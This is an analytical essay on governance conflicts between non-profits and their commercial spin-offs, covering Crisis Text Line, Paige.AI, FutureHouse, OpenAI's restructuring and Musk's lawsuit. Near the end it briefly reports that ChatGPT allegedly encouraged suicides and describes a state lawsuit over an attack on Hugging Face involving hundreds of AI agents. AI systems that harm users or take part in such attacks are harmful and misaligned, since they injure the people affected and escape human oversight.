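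The limit hasn't yet made any difference. Enterprise brought in about $3.4 million in the year to June 2024, roughly 2% of the Foundation's revenue. Setting a limit at that stage was still sensible, because nobody had to give anything up. Once an organisation has used commercial income to hire staff, its directors will find a reason to raise the limit.

Under a 30% ceiling, a non-profit can take up to $3 from business for every $7 from elsewhere. With donations and grants of $7.8 million, the Mozilla Foundation could have accepted only $3.3 million from its companies in 2023, instead of the $18.6 million in royalties, plus dividends, that it received. If donations fall by half, the permitted business income also falls by half, just when the non-profit needs it most.

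It would be better to limit how much of the company's money the non-profit spends, and to save the rest. But a 30% limit would be too strict for Harbour Lab, which would have to cut its spending from $2.5 million to about $700,000. Wikipedia can keep to such a limit because millions of people donate to it. The lab could start by saving a fifth of what the company pays, or $400,000 a year, and spending $2.1 million. In just under five years, it would have enough to run for eighteen months without the company.

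## When the same people run both organisations

A non-profit with plenty of savings can still get a bad deal from its company if the people who negotiate for it stand to gain from the company's success. In an ordinary licence negotiation, the seller wants a high price, the buyer wants a low one, and either can refuse the deal, so the result can be roughly fair even if both are selfish. But the same director ran Harbour Lab and Harbour Health when they agreed the licence for the X-ray model, so nobody had a strong reason to push for a high price.

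Outside investors don't solve this problem, because they bargain for the company. They would want the lab to accept a royalty of 2% rather than 10%.

A professor who starts a company usually has to negotiate with the university's licensing office, whose staff own no shares in the company. A small laboratory rarely has such an office, and its founders may be the only people who understand what they are selling.

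### How shares, salaries and future jobs tilt the terms

Suppose the director receives 5% of Harbour Health's shares, which leaves the lab with 38%. An honest valuer could defend any royalty between 3% and 7%, and the director settles on 3% instead of 5%. On sales of $40 million, the lab loses $800,000 a year. After paying 21% tax on the money it saves, the company has $632,000 more profit each year. If investors value the company at 15 times its profit, its value rises by about $9.5 million and the director's shares gain $474,000, while the director's salary from the lab stays the same.

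The director may not have lied to anyone. The lab's own shares have gained $3.6 million in value, which is a reasonable argument for a low royalty, although the lab can't spend the gain until it sells shares.

Salaries and future jobs have a similar effect on people who don't yet own a stake in the company. For example, an engineer who lists the code that the licence covers may be due to join the company a month later. That engineer has little reason to insist that the company share its improvements with the lab, and might annoy a future employer by doing so.

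The conflict continues after both sides sign. If Harbour Health paid a royalty late, the director would have to both send and receive the demand for payment. The lab could have strong rights to audit the company or end the licence but never use them.

Some overlap makes sense because founders know the technology, investors often back a company because of them, and a founder who cares about the mission may keep the company closer to it than a hired manager would. These are good reasons to let a founder run both organisations for a few months, but not to let the founder set the price.

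### What the law forbids

Private benefit, an unjustified private gain from charitable assets, brings extra penalties when the person who gains is an insider. The insider owes a tax of 25% of the unjustified gain, and a further tax of 200% if they don't repay that gain with interest. Directors who knowingly approve such a deal can owe 10% of the unjustified gain themselves, up to $20,000 for each transaction.

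For these taxes, an insider is anyone who had substantial influence over the charity in the previous five years. Close relatives count too, and so does any company in which insiders together hold more than 35% of the votes. If Harbour Lab's founders held 40% of the votes in Harbour Health and the company underpaid the lab by $1 million, the company would owe $250,000 in tax and have to repay the $1 million. If the founders held only 5%, the IRS would probably have to work out how much they had gained through their shares, which would be a small part of what the lab lost.

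When only outside investors gain, these taxes don't apply. The IRS can still revoke the charity's exemption, but this punishes the organisation that was underpaid.

### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line has offered free counselling by text message since 2013. Trained volunteers answer people who may be suicidal, some of them children, and by early 2025 the charity had handled nearly 10 million conversations in the United States. Records of these conversations show how people calm each other down, so they are also useful to a company that sells customer service software.

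From February 2016 the charity invited academic researchers to apply for access to conversations with identifying details removed. Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on "Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships"*, reproduces the promises on the charity's website at the time. Asked whether it was selling the data, the charity answered, "Nope. Heck no. Not gonna happen. Yuck. Gross." It also promised no commercial use, "Never ever ever."

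By 29 July 2017 the charity had removed this language. Days later it told its data ethics committee that the research programme would close at the end of September. Loris.ai was formed as a for-profit company on 16 November and received a licence to use the conversation data on 10 January 2018. Nancy Lublin, the charity's founder, was chief executive of both organisations.

In return, Loris promised the charity a share of its revenue, and the charity held a stake in the company, according to Silicon Republic's summary of a Politico investigation. The two organisations had the same chief executive for at least a year and a half.

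The technology researcher danah boyd, a founding member of the charity's board, explains how it reached the decision in *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022). Volunteers kept telling the board that their training helped them at work, and the founder proposed selling similar training to companies. The charity needed a steady income, but it had refused to sell its data outright, and the board had serious doubts about billing insurers. The directors considered a paid training unit inside the charity but feared it would distract from the crisis service, so they let the founder start a separate company.

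The board did reject plans that would have given Loris full access to the charity's systems, and it modelled the data agreement on the one it used with researchers. The charity also kept what boyd calls a significant share of the company and the right to a board seat. Some directors hoped for dividends or a profitable sale, but boyd voted yes because better training for the public might reduce the need for a crisis line. "Knowing what I know now, I would not have," boyd wrote.

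In June 2020 staff raised serious concerns about how the charity was run, and boyd became chair. The board froze the agreement with Loris and planned to reconsider it in 2022, after hiring a permanent chief executive. When Loris asked the founder to leave its board, the charity did not nominate a replacement. This was understandable because the charity's board had more urgent problems, but the charity lost a source of information about a company that had held its most sensitive data.

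Reierson, a former volunteer, is more critical. He argues that the charity misled people in crisis, and that a link to terms of service is not meaningful consent from someone in that state. He also cites Megan Ranney, a member of the data ethics committee, who said that the charity had not told the committee about the change to its website or its part in creating Loris. The committee reported to the charity's chief data scientist. Seven committee members also co-wrote a 2019 paper that presented the research programme as a model of ethical data sharing. According to Reierson, the paper explained that the charity had decided against a spin-off company for sharing research data, but did not mention Loris.

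Politico published its investigation on 28 January 2022. The charity first defended itself, partly by citing the 2019 paper. On 31 January it announced that it had ended the data sharing and asked Loris to delete what it had received.

Dena Trujillo, who has since become chief executive, answered Reierson in the same journal with *Response From Crisis Text Line to "Commentary on 'Protecting User Privacy'"* (Trujillo, 2025). She wrote that the charity had never made money from information that could identify people, that Loris had not accessed any data after early 2020, and that the charity had been open about the relationship. She pointed out that Loris did not exist during the research pilot. She also disclosed that she had been an unpaid member of the charity's board and had worked for Omidyar Network, which invested in Loris, though she never held shares in Loris.

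Much of this is compatible with Reierson's account. The charity could have announced Loris in 2018 and still have failed to consult its ethics committee in 2017. Loris was formed after the pilot, but the promise had disappeared before Loris was formed. The dates suggest that the charity dropped the promise so that it could make a commercial deal, but no published document proves this. Reierson has asked for the internal records.

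Trujillo also wrote that the charity "did not receive financial gain" from the relationship. This is a good answer to the accusation that it profited from people's distress but a poor one to the question of private benefit, because it means a private company used the charity's data for about two years and the charity earned nothing. The charity may just have been unlucky, since a stake in a young company often turns out to be worthless. Trujillo did not explain what happened to the stake, and neither the charity nor boyd has published a valuation from 2018 that would show whether the terms were fair when the board approved them.

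### Memorial Sloan Kettering and Paige.AI

Memorial Sloan Kettering, a non-profit cancer hospital in New York, made a similar deal at about the same time. In September 2018 ProPublica and The New York Times reported that the hospital had given the start-up Paige.AI exclusive rights to use its archive of 25 million tissue slides, along with decades of its pathologists' work on them. Paige wanted to use this material to train AI to recognise cancer.

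Three of the company's founders were hospital insiders: David Klimstra, who headed the pathology department; the head of a research laboratory; and a member of the hospital's executive board. Three other board members had invested in the company. The hospital also held shares, so it got something in return for its archive, but people connected with the hospital stood to gain on both sides of the contract.

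Many of the hospital's pathologists objected. They and their predecessors had built the archive over about sixty years, and a few colleagues now owned part of a company that depended on it. They also questioned using patients' data commercially without the patients' knowledge, even with names removed.

Klimstra said he would give up his stake. The hospital then stopped employees who represented it on company boards from keeping the shares or fees they were paid for it, and in January 2019 it barred its top executives from the boards of drug and healthcare companies. An outside law firm's review, reported that April, found that officials had repeatedly broken the hospital's conflict-of-interest rules.

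The company did produce useful software for detecting prostate cancer, which US regulators authorised in 2021 as the first AI product of its kind in pathology. But when Tempus, a health data company, bought Paige in 2025, it paid about $81 million, much less than investors had put in. The insiders may therefore have gained far less than their colleagues feared. Still, the hospital had to decide in 2018, when nobody knew that, and it had let people with shares in Paige hold senior positions at the hospital.

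### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

When Sam Rodriques and Andrew White launched Edison Scientific in November 2025, they wrote that they would run both it and FutureHouse "for the time being", under strict controls on self-dealing. The arrangement continued into 2026. White told the podcast Latent Space in January that he was running both. Edison Scientific lists Rodriques as chief executive and director of both, and the Milken Institute's 2026 speaker page, *Samuel Rodriques*, also lists him as chief executive of both.

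| Person | Role at FutureHouse | Role at Edison |
|---|---|---|
| Sam Rodriques | Co-founder, chief executive, director | Co-founder, chief executive, director |
| Andrew White | Co-founder, head of science | Co-founder, chief technology officer |
| Tony Kulesa | Founding director | Head of sales and marketing; partner at an investor, Pillar VC |
| Tom Kalil | Director | None disclosed |
| Adam Marblestone | Director | None disclosed |

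Kulesa's position is the least obvious conflict. FutureHouse says he helped to build it from the start and joined its first board. *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science* (Rodriques and White, 2025) names his firm, Pillar VC, as one of two funds that backed Edison at its founding. He seems to have left the non-profit's board before then, because Impala's profile *FUTURE HOUSE INC*, based on 2024 figures, lists only Rodriques, Kalil and Marblestone as board members. Nothing public suggests that Kulesa negotiated for FutureHouse. But because one of its founding directors now works for both Edison and an Edison investor, FutureHouse has a particular need to show who represented it.

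If the board was still the same in 2025, Kalil and Marblestone could have approved the deal without Rodriques. FutureHouse has not disclosed whether they did, whether they had their own lawyer, or whether they own any Edison shares. The licence terms and any stake FutureHouse holds in Edison are also undisclosed. The founders have not described the strict controls any further.

FutureHouse calls the two organisations independent. They aren't independent in the everyday sense, since they share an office and the same person manages both, but the description may be accurate if each has its own board and most directors sit on only one of them.

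Shares in Edison could matter a great deal to FutureHouse's finances. The non-profit spent $9.5 million in 2024, took in $4.5 million and had net assets of $12.7 million, according to Impala. The price investors paid for their shares in Edison is undisclosed, but if their $70 million bought 20% of the company, it would be worth $350 million. If FutureHouse had held 10% beforehand, the share Manchester takes for software, its remaining 8% would be worth $28 million, or almost three years of spending. If it had received no shares, the founders and investors would own that 8% instead.

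Edison gives academics and students 650 free credits a month, worth $200 at the subscription price and enough for three runs of Kosmos, its main research system. Rodriques and White added, "I can't promise we'll keep this up forever." The offer is generous, but it goes to the public at Edison's discretion, so it can't count as payment to FutureHouse. FutureHouse's own access to Edison's technology could be payment, depending on how long it lasts and whether Edison can withdraw it.

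### Which safeguards would have helped

The usual starting point is to let only independent directors decide for the non-profit. They should have no shares in the company, no job there and no expectation of one, and they need the power to refuse. This would probably have changed the Paige deal, because the hospital's board included a founder and several investors. It might not have changed the Loris deal, because nothing in boyd's account suggests that most of the charity's directors had money in Loris. They approved the deal because they believed in the founder and the idea. Requiring the consent of an ethics committee that reported to the board would have been more useful there, since its members knew about the promises made to researchers.

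Independent directors need their own lawyer. A lawyer who acts for both organisations will record what the founders have agreed, and has no client who wants advice that the lab should ask for a veto or a larger stake. A separate lawyer might have got Crisis Text Line a guaranteed minimum payment, but could well have also advised that the licence was legal, because the charity's terms of service already gave it broad rights over the data. Of the three cases, FutureHouse probably had the most to gain from a separate lawyer, because its contract covers systems that both organisations will keep developing.

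An outside valuation helps if the independent directors choose the valuer, and Apollo's version is weak on this point. Competing offers are better still. Memorial Sloan Kettering owned an archive that other companies would surely have wanted, and bids from three of them would have tested Paige's price more convincingly than any valuation report. For Loris, a valuation would have answered the question about private benefit, but not the larger objection that people in crisis had not knowingly agreed to commercial use.

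Recusal means that a person with a conflict leaves the room, doesn't vote and, ideally, doesn't prepare the papers. It works well for a single decision. At Crisis Text Line, recusal from the final vote alone would have come too late, because the founder had already brought the proposal to the board and persuaded it. At FutureHouse the conflict comes up almost every week. If a FutureHouse researcher finds a better way to search scientific papers, for example, the non-profit could publish it at once or let Edison turn it into a product first. A chief executive who stepped aside from every such choice would have little left to do, so the better remedy is a separate chief executive for the non-profit. At $400,000 a year, one would cost about 4% of what FutureHouse spent in 2024.

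Written comparisons are valuable. Under US tax rules, a charity's deal with an insider is presumed fair if directors without a conflict approve it in advance, rely on data about comparable deals, and record their reasons promptly. The IRS then has to produce evidence that the price was wrong. Harbour Lab's directors might record that they looked at five software licences with royalties of 2 to 8%, along with why they chose 5% and who left the room. Such a record might not have stopped the Loris deal, but would have made the deal much easier to judge. Four years later, boyd wrote, "I don't remember every one of the options we discussed."

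Limits on insiders' shares would have made the most difference at Memorial Sloan Kettering. The pathologists who complained of unfairness objected mainly to colleagues owning part of the company. If the hospital had held those shares, or divided them among the staff who built the archive, it would have resolved most of that complaint, but not the one about patients' consent. A complete ban on insiders' shares is harder to defend for Edison, because investors want founders to own a large stake in their company. FutureHouse could instead require anyone with Edison shares to give up authority over the contract, or replace "for the time being" with a fixed date by which the founders must choose one organisation.

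Of the safeguards, publishing the terms would most clearly have changed the Loris case. The charity's board had known about the data sharing for four years, and ended it within three days of Politico's article. Trujillo is right that the relationship was never secret, but an announcement aimed at business customers doesn't reach a teenager texting for help. If the charity had shown its volunteers and ethics committee the licence in 2017, alongside the promise it was about to break, it would probably have had to choose between the two before sharing any data. If the hospital had published its terms, its pathologists would likewise have objected before it signed the contract instead of afterwards.

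Edison and FutureHouse could still publish the length of the licence, what FutureHouse receives for it, who approved it and which directors own shares, while keeping customer prices and technical details confidential. If the terms are fair, publishing them would do the founders very little harm and would answer most of the questions about their two jobs.

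## Who can enforce the non-profit's rights

Publishing a contract lets outsiders see that a company has broken it, but it doesn't let them sue. Suppose Harbour Health has sales of $30 million and reports only $20 million to Harbour Lab. At a royalty of 5%, it owes the lab another $500,000. Normally only the lab can claim the money, because only the lab and the company signed the contract. The lab's directors decide whether to sue, and if they own shares in the company or hope to work there, they may accept a poor explanation or never ask for one.

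If the directors of an ordinary company are disloyal, its shareholders can sue on the company's behalf, and they have a reason to because the company's losses reduce the value of their shares. A non-profit has no owners who can do this.

### Directors, donors and the public

A single honest director is the best-informed person who might act. In California, a charity's directors can sue their colleagues. In *Holt* (1964), some trustees of an osteopathic college sued to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school, and the state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead. In *Turner v. Victoria* (2023), the same court held that a director who loses her seat during such a lawsuit can continue it. Otherwise the majority could end the case by voting her out.

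Directors have less power to sue in Delaware, where OpenAI's non-profit is incorporated. The state's Supreme Court held in 2008 that a director could not sue on a company's behalf just because he was a director. That case concerned a business, but because of it, Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, the two Foundation directors who don't sit on the company's board, could not count on a court hearing their case if the other directors refused to act.

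Donors know what the charity promised them, but a completed gift generally gives them no right to supervise how the charity uses it. They can reserve that right in writing, though someone who gives $50 is very unlikely to negotiate such a clause. If the donors who gave Harbour Lab its $10 million had required it to license the model only at fair market value, and had reserved the right to enforce this, they could probably sue if it charged less.

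Members of the public usually can't sue. This protects charities from lawsuits by everyone who dislikes their decisions, but it means the public can only complain or campaign. As a partial exception, California's attorney general may let a private person, called a relator, sue on the state's behalf under the office's supervision.

Elon Musk and Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, applied for this status, and the attorney general refused in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). Fidelity's *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that the attorney general's office said Musk had not shown that his joining forces with the state would benefit the public. The office also said he appeared to want OpenAI's charitable assets for himself, since he had led a $97 billion bid for control two months earlier. Musk's lawyer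 replied that Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its non-profit structure stayed unchanged. The office declined to reconsider that June, according to MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025).

The refusal was reasonable, but the difficulty is a general one, because suing a company the size of OpenAI costs millions of dollars and a person willing to spend that much on a charity's behalf may well be a competitor.

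### The tax authority and the attorneys general

The non-profit files a return with the IRS every year, and the IRS can demand its records. The IRS audits well under 1% of charities a year, and it usually has only three years after a return is filed to assess more tax. It can tax insiders who take too much and press them to repay the excess, but it can't sue Harbour Health for the missing $500,000. It might not notice the shortfall, since the lab's return lists only the royalties it received.

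State attorneys general have much wider powers. They can demand documents, and ask a court to block a transaction, remove a charity's directors or recover its assets. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice acknowledges that in OpenAI's case these are "all of humanity". That is a large responsibility for an office that serves a state of about a million people. Many states have only a few lawyers to oversee all their charities, and these lawyers often learn of a problem from a newspaper or a complaint.

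Most attorneys general are also elected, including those of Delaware and California. Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, covered the OpenAI restructuring for a year. The legal experts he spoke to thought the law required OpenAI to prove that the change would advance its mission. Lovely came to think the decision was ultimately political, because two elected officials had to decide whether to obstruct one of the most powerful organisations in the world. OpenAI executives had told The Wall Street Journal that the company might leave California if it didn't get its way. Sam Altman later wrote that he had told California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that OpenAI would not threaten to leave if sued.

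### Musk's lawsuit

Musk got his case into federal court anyway by arguing that his $38 million in donations had created a charitable trust, so OpenAI held the money for a specific charitable purpose. He sued in August 2024 for breach of that trust and for unjust enrichment, the claim that Altman and Greg Brockman had kept gains they had no right to. He also accused Microsoft of helping with the breach.

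Elon Musk asked for the damages to go to OpenAI's charitable arm and for Altman to be removed from the board, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). He also wanted to end OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*.

The trial in Oakland, California, began in late April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Molo, Musk's lawyer, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos. Altman and Brockman repeated OpenAI's account of Musk's failed bid for control, and added that he had sued only after starting a competitor. OpenAI also argued that it had never promised to remain a non-profit for ever.

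On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, was already hearing evidence on remedies without the jury when the clerk interrupted with the news. An expert for Musk, who traced $134 billion of OpenAI's value to Musk's donations, had been testifying for an hour. The jury was only advisory, so the decision was the judge's. She adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. The American Bazaar quotes her as saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding and that she had been ready to dismiss "on the spot".

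Musk had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust. OpenAI argued that the period had run out because his direct donations stopped in 2017 and the for-profit company was founded in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was not complete, or that he was not aware of it, until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. Before the trial, the judge twice declined to decide the question herself because the two sides disagreed about the facts.

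The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury answered only the questions about timing on its verdict form. The jury made no finding on whether the donations created a trust, whether anyone breached it, or whether Altman and Brockman enriched themselves unjustly. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality", while OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt called it "substantive". Savitt has a point, because the jury had to choose between two accounts of what happened and when, and it rejected Musk's.

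Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. It is unclear whether he had filed by early December 2026. Appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact, and even if Musk won the appeal, the most likely result would be another trial.

### When the value appears after the deadline

Suppose Harbour Lab licenses its model to Harbour Health for a royalty of 2% of sales when a fair rate is 5%. Harbour Health has sales of $2 million, $4 million and $6 million in its first three years, so the lab loses $360,000, which might not cover the cost of taking the case to trial. Sales then rise to $40 million and $200 million in the next two years, and the lab loses another $7.2 million. The case is now worth bringing, but a three-year time limit that began at signing has expired.

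Courts often start the time limit for suing only when the victim discovered the wrong, or should have. That rule helps the lab if the director hid evidence that 5% was fair. It doesn't help if the lab's board knew all the facts in the first year but didn't expect the company to do so well, because underestimating the size of a loss doesn't delay the time limit.

In OpenAI's case, a three-year limit running from the creation of the partnership in March 2019 would have expired in March 2022, eight months before the release of ChatGPT. A donor who sued in time would have been suing over an interest that the non-profit's own books valued at almost nothing.

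Time limits are justified because witnesses forget, and investors need to know that the company they are funding owns its technology. Without a limit, a donor could also wait to see whether the company succeeded and sue only if it did. Savitt accused Musk of similarly "sitting on" his claims to use against a competitor.

The form of payment also affects the deadline for suing. If Harbour Lab sells its model too cheaply, the deadline runs from a single date. If the company instead underpays a royalty, each underpayment usually has its own deadline, so the lab can still claim the most recent ones in the tenth year. Harbour Health could also agree in the contract not to rely on the deadline until an independent valuer has reviewed the price in year five, although courts don't always enforce such promises.

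Attorneys general may have longer to act. California's attorney general has ten years to sue to enforce a charitable trust, so could probably challenge OpenAI's 2019 transfer until about March 2029. The verdict against Musk doesn't bind the state, because it was not a party to his case.

### How the states reviewed the 2025 restructuring

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began her review on 9 October 2024, after news that OpenAI planned to convert. She hired outside lawyers and the investment bank Moelis & Company as financial adviser, and worked with Bonta's office in California. She said she aimed to put the safety mission ahead of profit, keep the non-profit in control, and get it fair treatment in both money and access to the technology. In May 2025, under pressure from both states, OpenAI dropped its plan to end the non-profit's oversight of the company.

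The attorneys general also used the review to press OpenAI about its products. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, they wrote to the board that making AI safe was part of its charitable mission and that their offices would enforce this. OpenAI announced changes to ChatGPT the day before the states signed off.

Delaware issued a "Statement of No Objection" to the restructuring, with conditions, and California signed a memorandum of understanding in which its Attorney General agreed not to object. Neither state formally approved the restructuring. California's memorandum relies on OpenAI's representations and on the deal being "fair or reasonable from a financial point of view" to the non-profit, and is conditional on OpenAI having left out no material facts. Delaware's announcement gives none of Moelis's figures, so outsiders can't check how Moelis valued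 the profits above the old caps.

The lawyer who signed the memorandum for the non-profit was a deputy general counsel at one of OpenAI's operating companies. This is not improper, but it suggests that the non-profit had few staff of its own to defend its interests.

Jennings defended the outcome as the result of "a long and intensive negotiation". Bonta defended it in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) by saying that the concessions ensured OpenAI would use charitable assets for their intended purpose and prioritise safety. He also listed OpenAI's commitment to stay in California, which is good for the state's economy but has little to do with protecting a charity.

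In its letter to Bonta that May, OpenAI had said that its most powerful detractors, including Musk, were promoting a "false narrative" and stood to profit if OpenAI failed. It described the revised plan as the result of serious deliberation and talks with civic leaders and both attorneys general.

Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff called the agreement "a hastily arranged deal", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Lawyer Vows Legal Fight to Unwind OpenAI Restructuring* (2025). OpenAI gave California formal notice of the final transaction only about two weeks before the signing, but the states had been investigating for more than a year. Lovely makes the better criticism that the attorneys general had the power to block the restructuring and chose not to. They still got much more for the non-profit than OpenAI first offered, as many critics accept. Not For Private Gain called the result a substantial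 improvement on the original proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission.

### If OpenAI breaks the terms

California can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no fine for a breach, so Attorney General Rob Bonta would have to ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. If OpenAI gave him false or incomplete information, he could also argue that his promise not to object no longer holds. Neither side can end the memorandum alone. Delaware also reserved the right to go to court.

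The states also still have their ordinary powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argues that they could intervene if the Foundation's directors failed to remove company directors who undermined the mission, or if the safety committee allowed a dangerous release for commercial reasons. These powers reach less of the business than before, because the non-profit now controls less of it. But the agreements may lead to more supervision in practice, because it is easier to show that a company missed a reporting deadline than that a director was disloyal.

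Some of the terms would be very hard to enforce. For example, the company must publish the OpenAI Charter as the principles it will follow. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first, and to start assisting it. A lawyer in Jennings's office called the Charter one of the key concessions. But the promise is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain says it would have to be there to be legally binding. OpenAI could also argue at length about whether a rival was close to AGI or safety-conscious enough.

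Even with regular meetings, the attorneys general depend on OpenAI for much of their information. When the Foundation gives notice of a major change, California can hire experts and charge the Foundation rather than the company for them. Not For Private Gain called on the states to go further and demand written records, made at the time, of how the safety committee reached its most important decisions.

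Undoing the restructuring would be the most powerful remedy but also the least likely, because investors have since bought shares on the basis of the new structure. A stock market listing would add many thousands more investors. A judge would be more willing to order the company to give the Foundation additional shares, since this would correct an unfair price without cancelling other investors' purchases.

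### Calls to reopen the agreement

On 6 May 2026, while Musk's trial was still under way, EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of labour, philanthropic and civic groups, asked Bonta to revisit the agreement. It requested an independent valuation of the non-profit's assets before any stock market listing, and a review of whether the Foundation's governance protects those assets from conflicts of interest (Economic Security Project, *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition*, 2026). The coalition cited text messages between Altman and Microsoft executives as a reason to ask whether Microsoft had chosen OpenAI's board.

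The coalition's most useful legal allegation is that OpenAI may have withheld important facts from Bonta, because his promise not to object depends on full disclosure. The coalition's announcement does not identify any such fact, and Bonta would need one. It values the non-profit's assets at $180 billion or more, slightly less than OpenAI's lawyers said its stake was worth. The coalition's stronger complaint is therefore about who controls the assets, since it wants an independent charity to control them.

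These demands continued after the verdict. In October 2026, *OpenAI Report Card* graded OpenAI on its first year under the memorandum and argued that it had never been realistic to expect the company to put its mission ahead of profits. Russell reports in *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* that EyesOnOpenAI has also asked Bonta to investigate a contract between OpenAI and the chip company Cerebras.

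Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over a different matter, the July attack on Hugging Face, which involved hundreds of AI agents and lasted about two and a half days. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper oversight. The case rests on the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which apply to any business.

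Attorneys general may prefer such laws because they don't require proof of what a charity's directors were thinking. In June 2026, 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI over user safety, data and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). But these cases don't recover anything for the non-profit. Bonta's suit names the OpenAI Foundation as a defendant alongside the company, so the official responsible for protecting the Foundation's assets is also seeking penalties that the Foundation might have to pay.

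### Blue Cross of California

Regulators got a much clearer result from non-profit health insurers in the 1990s. In 1993 Blue Cross of California moved most of its business into a new for-profit company, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to the public. Blue Cross argued that it was still a non-profit and owned the rest of WellPoint, so it had not converted and did not have to give its assets to charity. OpenAI's non-profit was in a similar position after 2019, because its main work was in a company it controlled.

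Consumer groups and state legislators objected, and the department that licensed health plans pressed Blue Cross to give the public the full value of its assets. In 1996 two new foundations, the California Endowment and the California HealthCare Foundation, received about $3 billion in cash and WellPoint shares.

The regulator had more power than Bonta and Jennings because a health insurer can't operate without a licence. Maryland's insurance commissioner used similar authority in 2003 to reject the sale of another Blue Cross insurer, CareFirst, partly because he considered the price too low. An AI company doesn't need such a licence, so the attorneys general could only threaten to sue.

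The insurers' assets were also much easier to value. WellPoint's shares had traded on the stock market for three years, so anyone could value Blue Cross's holding by multiplying its number of shares by the market price. An insurer without a share price can still be valued using its years of accounts, the monthly payments from its millions of customers, and the share prices of its competitors. If similar insurers sell for 14 to 16 times their yearly profit, one that earns $200 million is worth between $2.8 billion and $3.2 billion. By contrast, raising the chance of great success from 5% to 10% increased the value of Harbour Lab's licence by two-thirds.

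Regulators had also learned from several Californian health plans that converted to for-profit status in the 1980s for sums that looked tiny once investors began trading their shares.

OpenAI was easier to value in 2025 than in 2019 because private investors had recently put a price on the whole company. The Foundation's new shares were therefore fairly easy to value, but the profits above the caps, which it gave up in exchange, were not. Outside investors had already paid for much of OpenAI, so the Foundation's 26% can't be compared directly with the Blue Cross settlement, in which the public received nearly everything the non-profit owned.

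The Blue Cross foundations had to sell most of their WellPoint shares over the following years. They then had no company to supervise and no financial reason to protect one. The OpenAI Foundation kept its shares and its control, so it can halt a dangerous release. But it still relies on its directors to enforce its rights, and most of them also sit on the company's board.
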